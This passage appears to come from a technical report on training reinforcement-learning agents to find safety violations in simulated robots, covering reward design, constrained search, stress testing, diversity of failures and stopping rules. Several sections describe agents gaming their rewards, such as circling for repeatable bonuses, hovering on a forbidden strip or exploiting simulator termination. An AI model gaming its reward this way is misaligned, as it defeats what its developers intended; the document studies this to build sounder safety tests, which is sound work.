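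### Four rewards for the same delivery

Developers could train the agent on the task reward alone, or add β points for every second on the strip. They could instead add a single bonus, B, on arrival if the robot has crossed the strip. They could also have the agent maximise its time on the strip while keeping its return at or above a minimum, δ. The table shows the best policy for each option when both forbidden routes are open.

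| Reward | Best policy | Time on strip | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | Cross directly | 2 s | 7 s |
| Bonus per second, β below 0.5 | Cross directly | 2 s | 7 s |
| Bonus per second, β between 0.5 and 4 | Wait on the strip, then deliver | 25 s | 30 s |
| Bonus per second, β above 4 | Stay on the strip | 27.5 s | Never |
| Single bonus on completion | Cross directly | 2 s | 7 s |
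| Maximum time on strip, return at least 4 | Wait briefly, then deliver | 7 s | 12 s |

### Task reward alone

An agent trained on the task reward crosses the strip because that route is quicker. The agent needs no information about the rule, so the method works even when the simulator leaves out the hazard. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that can reach its goal over either of two bridges. In the real world, a lion occupies the quicker bridge, but the simulator contains no lion, so an agent trained there takes that bridge. Anwar and colleagues infer the constraint from an expert's choice of the slower bridge. In a violation search, engineers would see the agent's route and have to remember that the lion is there.

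There is some evidence that pursuing reward finds violations efficiently when a tempting shortcut exists. Liu and colleagues distorted sensor readings on six tasks with simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots. Distortions chosen to raise task reward caused more violations than ones chosen to raise cost on three tasks, about as many on two and slightly fewer on one. The largest difference was on a running task for the four-legged robot, where the average cost was 121 with distortions chosen to raise reward and 66 with ones chosen to raise cost. However, Liu and colleagues considered only problems with a tempting shortcut, and they attacked existing policies instead of training new ones.

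Training on the task reward never reveals the 13-second route, however long it lasts, because the permitted route always returns half a point more. But on the real campus, if the developers fence off the 7-second crossing and a crowd then delays the robot on the permitted route by more than a second, the 13-second route will return the highest reward.

The way a simulator responds to a violation can also create an incentive that isn't part of the task. Many simulators end a run when the robot breaks a rule. If this one did, an agent that had not yet learned to find the door would lose 15 points by wandering until the time limit, but only 1.25 by driving straight onto the strip, which would end the run after 2.5 seconds. The agent would learn to drive onto the strip, and its behavior would give the developers no information about the shortcut.

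*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes a flaw in a training method where a violation raises the probability of termination and shrinks that step's reward in proportion. Because penalties shrink too, a violation can improve a negative reward. For example, if a step earns 1 point for the task and loses 3 for using too much power, its net reward is −2, but a violation that raises the termination probability to one half improves it to −1. A search for violations should therefore let runs continue after the robot breaks a rule, which is also necessary to see whether it finishes the task.

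### A bonus for every second of violation

If the agent gets β points per second on the strip to make it look for violations, waiting there raises its return once β exceeds 0.5, because each extra second subtracts 0.5 points. The robot needs 2.5 seconds to reach the strip and another 2.5 to get from there to the door, so it can wait at most 25 seconds and still deliver. With the full wait, its return is 10 − 15 + 25β = 25β − 5. A robot that never leaves the strip gains another 2.5 seconds of bonus but loses the 10 points for arriving, for a return of 27.5β − 15. Staying gives the higher return when 2.5β exceeds 10, or β exceeds 4.

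Agents have exploited repeatable bonuses since at least 1998. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a simulated bicycle from that year that was rewarded for moving towards a goal and rode in small circles instead of reaching it. Anwar and colleagues built a track on which an agent was meant to drive laps and collect 3 points at each marked tile. The agent stepped back and forth on one tile and earned more than an expert driving properly. The same thing can happen in a search for collisions. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) reports a simulated person who collected reward for approaching a robot but never hit it.

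Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much damage such a bonus can do. Their agent had to cross a small grid to reach a goal and received a bonus for each step closer, with no deduction for moving away. Shuttling between two neighbouring cells was worth about 2 points in discounted bonuses, while reaching the goal was worth at most 1. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task. The bonus rewarded progress rather than violations, but it created the same cycle that keeps the delivery robot on the strip.

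One remedy is to make the reward for finishing much larger. In *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (2025), Turcato, Iovino and colleagues used GPT-4 to write rewards for a two-armed robot and set the completion reward by formula. The reward is ten times the maximum number of steps, multiplied by the larger of 1 and the sum of the bonuses available at a step. With β = 5 and one decision per second, the delivery robot would receive 10 × 30 × 5 = 1,500 points for arriving.

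The robot would now always reach the door, but only at the last moment, because undiscounted points are worth the same at 30 seconds as at 7, and each second of waiting still adds a net 4.5. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per second, a one-second delay reduces the value of arrival by 15 points, so the robot goes straight to the door. Turcato and colleagues make their argument against stagnation for γ below 1, so developers who copy the formula into an undiscounted search would lose this benefit.

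Large bonuses can also hinder learning even when they don't change which behaviour is best. In a toy task, Turcato and colleagues rewarded an agent for getting close to a target and added a constant bonus at every step. The agent learned less well with a bonus of 10 than with a bonus of 1, because the differences in reward due to distance were small compared with the total reward.

### One bonus for finishing unsafely

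If the agent receives the bonus B only once, on arrival, it has no reason to wait, because the direct crossing earns 6.5 + B and every second of delay reduces that by 0.5. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus avoids repeated accumulation but can still change which runs an agent prefers. That change is a drawback in ordinary training but the purpose of the bonus in a violation search. If the developers close the 7-second crossing in the simulator, any B above 0.5 makes the 13-second route better than the permitted one, and the agent can find it. A per-second bonus β would have to be between 0.25 and 0.5 to do the same without making the robot wait.

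The agent's observations need to include whether it has already crossed the strip, because otherwise two identical positions near the door could lead to different rewards. Developers can add the safety monitor's automaton state to the observations to provide this information.

The bonus B is the same whether the robot spends two seconds on the strip or seven, so the reward gives the agent no incentive to find a more dangerous version of the same shortcut. The agent also earns no bonus for violations during failed deliveries, which may be the worst ones. *SafeManip* (2026) tested robot policies on two sets of manipulation tasks. On one set, each policy broke at least one safety property in between 29% and 42% of its runs, including some that completed the task. Each time a safety-relevant situation arose, a violation was about 1.7 to 7 times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one.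 Developers who use a completion bonus should therefore also record violations in failed runs.

Learning from a single payment at the end can be slow, since an agent that never stumbles on an unsafe delivery never sees the bonus. Developers can add guidance that cancels out over the run. They choose a function Φ, called a potential, that is higher in states closer to the desired outcome, and add

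F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

at each step. When γ = 1, all the intermediate terms cancel, leaving Φ at the end of the run minus Φ at the start. If Φ is zero at the end, every run from the same start receives the same total, so the ranking of runs does not change. In an undiscounted search, Φ must also be zero when time runs out, or a robot that gets close to the door and stops there would keep points it should lose.

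Even this kind of guidance can affect how an agent behaves during training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried two potentials on a grid with a line of lava. One based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning, while one based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit and more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training. Halfway along the path, stepping into lava gave an immediate bonus of about 0.5, compared with 0.12 for the best step towards the goal, and the bonuses cancelled out only when they were all added up.

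Guidance rewards that do not cancel out can lead the agent away from violations. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes an agent that controlled the car in front of a self-driving car and earned reward for reducing the distance between them. On a left-turn route, this reward favoured steering that made collisions very rare.

### Maximum cost above a minimum return

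The remaining option is to search for the most serious violation that still leaves the task acceptably done:

maximise E[cost] subject to E[return] ≥ δ

This is the reversed form of safe reinforcement learning, with δ in place of the earlier ρ. *RedVLA* uses the same formula but changes the starting scene around a fixed robot policy, whereas here the agent's policy changes. On the short delivery, a return of at least 4 means arriving within 12 seconds. Getting to and from the strip takes 5 seconds, so the robot can spend at most 7 seconds there. This search finds a more serious violation than the direct crossing, and the robot still delivers as quickly as it would on the permitted route.

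No per-second bonus β makes this run the single best choice. Each additional second on the strip loses the same 0.5 points, so it is best to wait as long as possible if β is above 0.5 and not to wait at all if β is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every wait from 2 to 25 seconds is equally good. This is a general limitation of weighted sums of objectives. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) explains that they can recover only the trade-offs on the convex hull, roughly the outer edge of what is achievable. The 7-second wait lies on a straight section of that edge, between two corners, so it ties with its neighbours.

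The E in the formula means that the minimum applies to the average return, not to each run. A policy could wait 25 seconds on about 22% of its runs, for a return of −5, and cross directly on the others. Its average return would be 4 and its average time on the strip 7 seconds, the same as if it waited 7 seconds every time. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a related result, that policies between the corners can be built by mixing the policies at the corners. If engineers want every recorded run to be an acceptable delivery, they must apply the minimum to each run. For example, they could reward the agent for its time on the strip only on arrival, and only if that run's return is at least 4.

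Developers also need to distinguish whether a task can be completed from whether the robot completed it. *RedVLA* moves a single hazardous object and treats the task as still safely achievable. In some scenarios, however, the robot policies went for the hazardous object instead, and almost no run completed the task. *RedVLA* therefore counts unsafe runs that completed the task separately from those in which the robot only touched a relevant object. Most unsafe runs fell into one of these two groups, and in only a small fraction did the robot touch nothing relevant.

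δ determines which violations count. Setting it at 4, the best permitted return, excludes the 13-second route, even if the developers close the shorter crossing. Lowering it to 3.5 includes that route, but also allows eight seconds on the strip by the shorter crossing. Basing δ on the slowest delivery a customer would accept therefore seems better than basing it on the best safe return. The search then includes violations that return less than the best safe route, though the agent will still prefer the one with the highest cost.

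### Combining several constraints

A real robot has to follow several rules, and adding up the violations in a single score can hide the most serious ones. Suppose each second on the strip counts as 1 and hitting a pedestrian counts as 10. A robot that waits on the strip for 13 seconds scores 13, while one that crosses in 2 seconds and hits somebody scores 12, so a search for the highest score might never produce a collision.

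*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) ranks rules by priority instead. This benchmark for self-driving cars contains 19 objectives, from avoiding collisions with pedestrians to keeping to the centre of the lane. Each broken rule adds 2^m to a run's score, where m is the number of rules with lower priority. In one example with four rules, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1. A run that breaks the first rule and one of the last two scores 9, while a run that breaks all three lower rules scores 6. Using this score as the reward in a violation search would also remove the incentive to wait, because each rule counts once however long the violation lasts.

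However, the score is the same for a gentle bump and a high-speed crash. Chang and colleagues measure severity by the kinetic energy involved in the collision, and *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes using the vehicle's speed at impact. But once severity varies continuously, fixed weights can no longer guarantee the ranking, since a long enough minor violation can outweigh a light enough collision. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* shows that combining objectives into one number cannot recover a strict ranking in continuous domains. Developers can avoid the problem by training a separate agent for each important rule and ranking the recorded runs afterwards.

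Some rules may have no agreed order of priority. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, 2021) describes a search for failures under a partial ranking, in which some pairs of runs cannot be compared. This avoids arbitrarily deciding how many broken parcels are as bad as one blocked wheelchair ramp, for example, but the search may return several "worst" runs.

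Even for a single rule, the designer has to choose whether to add up violations over a run or take the largest. Chang and colleagues point out that the choice can change which runs look better. If a robot must keep 1 m away from people, coming 0.2 m too close for ten steps gives a total of 2 and a maximum of 0.2. Coming 0.9 m too close for one step gives 0.9 on both measures. An agent that maximises the total will hover just inside the 1 m limit, while one that maximises the largest violation will look for a near miss.

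### Excluding trivial violations

An agent learns whichever violation earns the highest total reward, and that violation may be of no interest to engineers. Suppose the permitted route runs alongside the strip and the 7-second crossing is closed. The robot can put one wheel over the edge for a twentieth of a second without losing any time. This earns 4 + B, which beats the 3.5 + B for the 13-second route, so the trivial violation hides the serious one. Requiring the whole robot to be on the strip for at least a second would solve this, provided that swerving on and off adds more than a second to the permitted route.

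Trivial violations are also common when the agent controls people or vehicles around the robot, because the agent can cause the accident itself. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, trained an agent to control a pedestrian and the sensor noise of a car approaching a crossing. When the agent was rewarded for any collision, it most often found crashes in which the car had done nothing wrong. In one example, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove past.

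They then applied Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules for how a vehicle should respond when a situation becomes dangerous. A collision counted only if the car had responded improperly for more than a chosen fraction of the run. In every collision found with this reward, the car behaved improperly at some point, and in most it did so for more than a quarter of the run. In one, the car failed to stop for a pedestrian because of sensor noise, a fault that its developers could fix. *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) goes further and penalises the attacking car for crashes that are its own fault.

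An exclusion rule can also be wrong. Corso and colleagues assumed that the car could react instantly, because their simulated car had no delay. They advise choosing such values carefully in industry, since the values affect which failures are found. If the rule wrongly classes a collision as the pedestrian's fault, the agent earns no reward for it, so training doesn't encourage the agent to repeat it. Developers can log excluded runs separately and inspect a sample, which gives them some chance of catching a mistake in the rule.

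## Training the agent and finding more than one unsafe strategy

The reward determines which strategy an agent would settle on if it could try everything. In practice it tries only a small part of what the simulator allows, so the strategy it finds also depends on how the developers train it.

Before training an agent, they should follow the advice in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* to run simple scripted policies, including a random one, one that does nothing and one known to be bad, and to repair the simulator if any of them produces impossible measurements. On the short campus delivery, a script that drives straight over the strip should arrive after 7 seconds with a cost of 2. If the logged time or cost differs, the simulator or the monitor has a bug, which a trained agent would probably exploit.

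### What the agent sees and controls

The agent should send the same kinds of command as the task policy, at the same rate. Fuchs and colleagues similarly restricted their simulated hockey player to the buttons and joysticks of a game controller, let it act only once every five frames and smoothed its joystick movements, so that a human could reproduce whatever it found. The equivalent restrictions for a robot are its speed limits, torque limits and emergency stop. If the simulation applies these to the agent's commands before they reach the motors, any violation the agent finds is one that these safeguards did not prevent.

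Suppose the campus robot's emergency stop triggers when something is within 1 m ahead, takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 1.5 m/s². At its top speed of 1.5 m/s, the robot travels 0.3 m before it brakes and another 0.75 m before it halts, 1.05 m in total, so it hits a stationary person at about 0.4 m/s. At 1.4 m/s, it would stop about 7 cm short of the person. An agent trained with the stop in place could find this collision, and the engineers would learn that the trigger distance is too short. If they left the stop out, the agent could ram people without the engineers learning whether the stop works.

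The log should record both the command the agent sent and the command the motors received. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists unlogged clipping among common simulator bugs. An engineer who sees only a 5 m/s command might dismiss a violation that occurred after the command was clipped to 1.5 m/s.

The agent can use exact positions from the simulator instead of the robot's own sensor readings. This usually makes learning easier, and it is enough to show that a strategy is physically possible. But such an agent might time its crossing to meet a pedestrian who is still hidden behind a building, which the real robot could not do on purpose. To find out what the task policy might learn, the developers should give the agent the same observations as the task policy.

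### Starting from the task policy or from scratch

Training can start from a copy of the task policy or from a network with random weights. A copy can already deliver parcels, so it reaches the door from the first run and has to learn only the violation. If it soon starts crossing the strip, that strategy is close to the robot's present behaviour, and further training on a flawed reward might lead the real policy to it too. An agent trained from scratch doesn't start from that behaviour, so it can find any strategy that the robot's body and limits allow, including ones the task policy would be very unlikely to reach.

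An agent that starts as a copy of the finished task policy can also explore too few actions. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) trained an agent to cause a collision by controlling a pedestrian and a car's sensor noise. In every published comparison, loading a network they had already trained in a simulator that needed less computation was faster than training from scratch. In several other cases, though, the loaded network found no failure where training from scratch did. They suspect that it had already narrowed the range of actions it tried. A finished task policy has probably narrowed its range as well, so a search that starts there and finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. Koren and colleagues advise trying the loaded network first and training from scratch if it fails, which seems sensible here too.

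Hand-written navigation code has no weights to copy. The developers could first train a network to imitate the code, but they would then also start from the network's mistakes in imitating it.

### How proximal policy optimisation works

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, changes a policy in small steps. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe a loop in which several copies of the simulation run the current policy for a fixed number of steps. For each action taken, the algorithm estimates the advantage A, which is how much better things went than expected from that state. It then adjusts the network to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If q is an action's new probability divided by its old one, the algorithm maximises the average of

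min(q × A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" holds q between the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, an action that had a 10% probability and turned out well earns no further credit once its probability passes 12%. The algorithm goes over the same batch several times, discards it and collects another. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, this version averaged 0.82. Without the clipping the average was −0.39, because on one task the policy became much worse than random.

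PPO can reinforce only actions the agent has tried, and rare actions can take many rounds to become common. If each round raised an action's probability by a fifth, an action that started at 1 in 1,000 would need about 34 rounds to reach one half. Developers can add an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for varying its actions. Fuchs and colleagues instead used soft actor-critic, an algorithm with this bonus built in, because their game ran slowly and the algorithm needs less data.

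Developers should run the monitor on all training runs and on the finished agent. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents spread evenly over the map early in training and later kept to a near-optimal path. An unsafe route that the agent tried and abandoned may therefore appear only in the early logs.

### Comparing with random search

Training an agent is worthwhile only if it finds something that random search would miss on the same budget. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared random testing with five methods that vary a policy's starting conditions. The policies under test drove a car up a hill, walked on two legs or drove through a simulated city. Random testing did better than many of the purpose-built methods on simple tasks, while guided search became more important on complex ones.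 The paper also reports that earlier studies often left random testing out of their comparisons.

Whether a trained agent finds more failures than another search method can depend on how the search budget is measured. In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to drive a car so that the vehicles behind it crashed while it stayed safe. They compared the agent with cross-entropy search, which samples many manoeuvres and shifts the sampling towards the ones that worked best. Over 1,000 simulations on a multi-lane road, the agent found about 155 failures and cross-entropy search about 118. In a single-lane platoon, the agent found about 104 and cross-entropy search about 528. The agent's simulations also took longer, at 7.2 seconds each on the multi-lane road compared with 2.2 for cross-entropy search. Given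 equal simulation time on that road, cross-entropy search would have found about two and a half times as many failures as the agent. A fair comparison therefore gives both methods the same computing time, including training time.

For an agent that controls the robot, random motor commands would be a weak baseline because the robot would mostly jitter around the depot. A better baseline is to pick random waypoints and let the robot's ordinary navigation drive through them. On the campus, this would probably find the crossing quickly, in which case reinforcement learning isn't needed to discover it.

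### Learning from weaker agents

Some violations are so rare that an agent has almost nothing to learn from. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 runs, after only 300,000 training runs. Another 300,000 runs of random testing would still have had roughly a 6% chance of producing no falls.

Earlier versions of the humanoid's policy had fallen much more often than the finished one, and the training log recorded those falls. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on this log to predict the probability of a fall, given the starting pose and the stage of training. To test the finished policy, they drew a batch of random starting poses, ran the policy only from the pose with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell.

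| Task | Runs to first failure, random | Runs to first failure, with predictor | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The run counts are medians over five policies. Measured in computing time, including the time to train the predictor, the method was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

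This method works only if weak policies fail in ways related to how the final policy fails. The predictor doesn't need to estimate the final failure rate accurately, because the search uses only the ranking of starting poses. But if the final policy has a new kind of failure, the earlier falls don't help find it. Replaying the starting poses that had caused falls in training took less work and often beat random testing. For one humanoid policy, replaying found no failures, because the policy had learned to handle those poses but still fell from others.

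The speed-ups of 2018 are not a fair guide to what developers should expect now. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) describes a method that also learns from related policies and cheaper simulators, but corrects their predictions with a limited number of results from the system being tested. It found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods in driving, manipulation and four-legged walking. This result is not directly comparable with that of Uesato and colleagues, because it counts failures found on a fixed budget, whereas they counted runs until the first failure. The 2026 paper also warns that failures in the related policies and simulators often do not occur in the system being tested. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) treats low reward as a sign that a failure is near.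 Where every successful run earns the same reward, as in a standard pole-balancing task, reward cannot guide the search, and the fallback is to spread tests evenly over the possible inputs.

These methods choose starting conditions for a fixed policy. Developers could apply the same idea to a violation-seeking agent by first weakening the safeguards. With the emergency stop described above, the robot can hit a stationary person only at speeds above about 1.46 m/s. If the stop triggered at 0.5 m instead of 1 m, the robot could hit the person at any speed above 0.96 m/s, so the agent would cause many more collisions during training. The developers could then move the trigger back to 1 m in stages as training continued. This proposal is an analogy, and it depends on collisions with the 0.5 m trigger resembling those with the 1 m trigger.

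### Starting near a known failure

When developers already have one example of a violation, they can train the agent backwards from it. Koren and colleagues took a collision from a fast simulator, replayed its actions in a slower, more accurate one, and started training ten steps before the end, so the agent had to find only the last few actions. Each time the agent caused a collision, they moved the starting point four steps earlier, until it could produce a collision from the beginning of the run. If the starting point moved back five times in a row without a collision, they rejected the example as an error in the fast simulator.

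They tested this on a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, with a different simplification in the low-fidelity simulator each time. The table gives the number of simulation steps needed to find a collision.

| Simplification in the cheap simulator | Expensive steps, direct search | Expensive steps, backward from scratch | Expensive steps, backward with loaded network | Cheap steps beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
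| Longer time steps | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
| Rounded positions and speeds | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| No filter on noisy measurements | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 112,000 |
| Much simpler perception | 135,000 | 6,330 | Not possible | 100,000 |

If a step took as long in the faster simulator as in the slower one, the backward algorithm trained from scratch would have saved time only in the last row. It saves time because the two simulators differ in speed, and that difference can be very large. In NVIDIA's DriveSim, 4,060 steps took ten hours, or about nine seconds each. At that speed, the 265,450 steps run first in the faster simulator would have taken 27 days.

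A violation-seeking agent could start from a violation that an engineer scripts or drives by hand. For the hinged jar, the robot might lift the jar with the lid open and carry it to the target. The developers would have to restore the monitor's state along with the simulator's. Otherwise, the monitor might miss the violation in a run that starts after the lift, and a run that starts with the monitor already in "broken" would reward the agent for a mistake it didn't make.

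But this guidance narrows the search. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that failures with no close counterpart in the simpler simulator become harder to find. Developers who have no example to start from can save promising states during the search and restart from those. Lu, Georgescu and Verwey (2022) did this in *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing* to find places where game characters get stuck or fall through the floor. Their method covered a 1.5 km by 1.5 km game world within ten hours on one machine, and explored far more than a reinforcement-learning agent with a curiosity bonus.

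### Paying for different failures

An agent that has found a high-reward strategy tends to repeat it, and retraining with a new random seed turns up fewer new strategies than one might expect. Fuchs and colleagues trained their hockey-playing agent from scratch 20 times and got only two strategies, one kind of shot from the left in nine runs and a backhand from the right in the other eleven.

Corso and colleagues instead paid their agent extra for failures unlike the ones it already had. They divide each path into n segments, take the centre of each segment and average the distances between corresponding centres:

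D = (distance₁ + distance₂ + … + distanceₙ) / n

If two campus routes have three segments each, with centres 0, 6 and 3 m apart, D is 3 m. The extra reward for a new failure is proportional to its average D from the best failures found so far. In a test with two cars and two pedestrians, a pedestrian was to blame for all 25 failures found with the ordinary reward. With the extra reward, a pedestrian was to blame for 15 of the 25 failures. In four others, a car came too close to a pedestrian through its own fault, and in the remaining six, the second car followed the first too closely.

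This measure compares only where things moved. Carrying a jar along the same path once with the lid open and once with it closed gives D = 0, although only one of the two is a violation. Developers of a robot arm would need to include forces, object states or which rule was broken in the comparison.

### Blocking a strategy and searching again

Fuchs and colleagues describe each strategy by the type of shot and the puck's position when the player shoots. After training one agent, they record its strategy and train a new agent that gets no reward for goals scored with the same type of shot from within 2 m of the recorded position. In ten rounds, which took 14 hours on a single computer, they found both strategies from the plain runs and eight others. The rule is easy to read, so a tester who wants more varied strategies can raise the distance from 2 m to 4 m.

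On the campus, the developers would block the direct crossing and hope the agent finds the 13-second one. If they withhold only the bonus B and the agent still earns the task reward, the direct crossing would return 6.5 and the 13-second crossing 3.5 + B, so B would have to exceed 3. If they instead set the whole return of a blocked run to zero, the 13-second crossing has to beat only the permitted route, which returns 4, so any B above 0.5 is enough.

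A block can miss some instances of a strategy if the strategy is described too crudely. One hockey agent shot from either of two places, depending on where it started. The recorded strategy was the average position, but the agent took about a third of its shots from outside the 2 m circle, so the next agent could still earn reward for shooting from those positions. Another agent scored without shooting at all, which the developers had not thought possible, and their program at first failed to record this strategy. Robot developers could avoid the averaging problem by grouping similar violations and blocking each group separately.

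### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search keeps a collection of what it finds and rewards filling gaps in that collection. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find scenes in which vision-language-action models fail at picking up and placing objects. Each scene is defined by 25 numbers that set the object positions, camera, lighting and colours. The collection is a grid of 100 by 100 cells, and a scene's cell depends on the model's internal activity when it first processes the scene. Scenes therefore compete for a cell only with others that the model processes similarly.

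The search proposes eight scenes at a time and runs the model four times in each. A scene's credit is its failure rate minus a threshold for its cell. The threshold starts at 0. Whenever a scene's failure rate exceeds the threshold, the threshold rises by a tenth of the difference. If scenes with a failure rate of 0.75 keep landing in one cell, the first gets a credit of 0.75, the second 0.675 and the eleventh only 0.26, so the search can soon get more credit from other cells. When progress stalls, the search restarts from the worst scene in one of the occupied cells, and from there it may reach scenes it could not have reached from the original one.

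Zhao and colleagues gave each method 3,200 runs and counted a scene as usable only if the model sometimes succeeded in it. On two of the three models, a search for the highest failure rate found about as many usable scenes as their diverse search, but its scenes clustered around a few arrangements. On the most robust model, π0.5, the diverse search also found more usable scenes. Sampling evenly over the full range of settings found no usable scenes for one of the models, because that model failed every time. These are failures to complete the task, not safety violations, so a safety search would have to replace the failure rate with the rate of violations.

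There is usually a trade-off between how many failures a method finds and how varied they are. Of the methods that Kang and colleagues tested, the one that found the most crashes was not very good at finding varied ones. The way failures are counted can hide a lack of variety. *Learning from the Test* (2026) counts each starting state that leads to a fault as a separate bug, and notes that this doesn't directly reflect how varied the behaviour is. Fifty crossings of the same strip from fifty starting points would count as fifty bugs, even though they are all the same strategy.

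A more recent option trains several agents together. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adapts PPO so that each agent's reward depends on what the rest of the population does. On tasks where agents learn from images, the population performed as well as ordinary PPO and was much more diverse. Hedayatian and colleagues wanted varied ways of doing a task well, but their method should also work with a reward for unsafe success. For a first search, blocking still seems better because engineers can see exactly what they have excluded.

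### When to stop

With blocking, it is safer to stop after several rounds in a row find nothing new than after the first such round, though no particular number is right for every robot. In the longest experiment by Fuchs and colleagues, the first ten rounds all found a strategy and the eleventh didn't, but nine of the next nineteen did. They stopped after 30 rounds and 48 hours, when only three of the last eleven rounds had found one.

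A single measure of progress can also mislead. In *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025), which searches for dangerous cut-ins by other cars, one indicator passed its threshold of 0.9 several times while the search was still inadequate. The search continued to 2,750 samples because a second indicator stayed low. *WM-Cov* (2026) proposes that testing of driving software stop only when, over a recent window of runs, coverage has almost stopped growing, few new kinds of valid failure have appeared, and the uncertainty about the failure rate is small. Simulator errors must also be rare, and no required category of test may have a gap.

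Setting such thresholds is partly a decision about risk. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that the stopping rule should depend on how much remaining risk the assessors will accept. A robot that carries parcels past a school should get a longer search than one that sorts them in a locked warehouse.

Even a strict stopping rule shows only that one particular search has stopped finding new strategies. *Learning from the Test* calls its bug count a lower bound, because a tester that explores too little will miss faults. Two of the hockey experiments differed only in their random seeds, and each found a strategy that the other missed. If a search finds nothing, the robot may be safe, or the agent may have had too little training, poor observations or an unlucky seed.

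### Planting a known flaw

Developers can distinguish these cases to some extent by deliberately putting a flaw into the simulator and checking whether the agent finds it. For the campus robot, they might make the emergency stop blind in a narrow sector to the left. A scripted run should first confirm that the robot can hit someone there and that the monitor reports it. They then train the agent with the same settings as the real search, using several seeds. If the agent finds the blind sector with only one seed in five, a single real run that finds nothing is weak evidence that the robot has no similar flaw.

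The most direct support for this comes from video games. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a test map in which one wall lacked collision detection, so players could walk through it. A scripted agent that followed the game's navigation map went round the wall, while an agent trained with PPO learned to go through it. On a similar map with five places where a player would get stuck, the trained agents revealed all five. Software testing offers further support, since engineers insert faults into programs to check whether their tests detect them. *μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to reinforcement-learning agents, using faults modelled on real developers' mistakes. The method could distinguish strong generators of test scenarios from weak ones. Neither study planted a gap in a robot's safeguards and used a violation-seeking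 agent to look for it, so the recommendation for robots is an inference from these results.

The planted flaw should be about as hard to find as the flaws that worry the developers. An agent that finds a missing wall may still miss a collision that requires a speed above 1.46 m/s and a person in a specific position, so it helps to plant several flaws of increasing difficulty, one at a time. The developers must then remove them and train again from the original starting point, because an agent that has learned to use the blind sector may keep looking for it and never try anything else.

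## Testing a fixed robot policy by changing its surroundings

An agent that controls the robot can find unsafe strategies that the robot's own policy would never use. To test that policy under difficult conditions, developers keep it fixed and search over its surroundings, such as people's walking paths, sensor readings, or the objects within reach. They only need to be able to run the policy in a simulator, without access to its internals.

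### Rewarding a likely failure

Adaptive stress testing, which Lee and colleagues applied to aircraft, searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. It favors likely sequences because almost any robot will hit something in hostile enough surroundings. A pedestrian who sprints at the campus robot from behind a hedge will probably cause a collision, but the developers learn little about their software from it.

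The method needs a probability model, p(x | s), which gives the probability of each disturbance x when the simulation is in state s. The model treats disturbances at different steps as independent, so the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the individual probabilities. The problem is to

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × … subject to the run ending in a failure

A reinforcement-learning agent maximises a sum, so the reward uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The agent receives

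- log p(x | s) at each step while the run continues
- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing

The miss distance helps most at the start, when the agent has not yet caused a failure but can still learn that passing the robot at 1 m is better than at 3 m. If no such measure exists, the developers can use a large fixed penalty, but the search may take much longer.

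Suppose a pedestrian near the campus robot makes one choice a second for five seconds. Each second, the pedestrian walks on with probability 0.9, stops with 0.09, turns back with 0.009 or runs at the robot with 0.001. Suppose also that two sequences of choices lead to a collision.

| Pedestrian's behaviour | Outcome | Probability | Return if R_E = 0 | Return if R_E = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks on throughout | Robot passes 2 m away | 0.59 | −2.53 | −2.53 |
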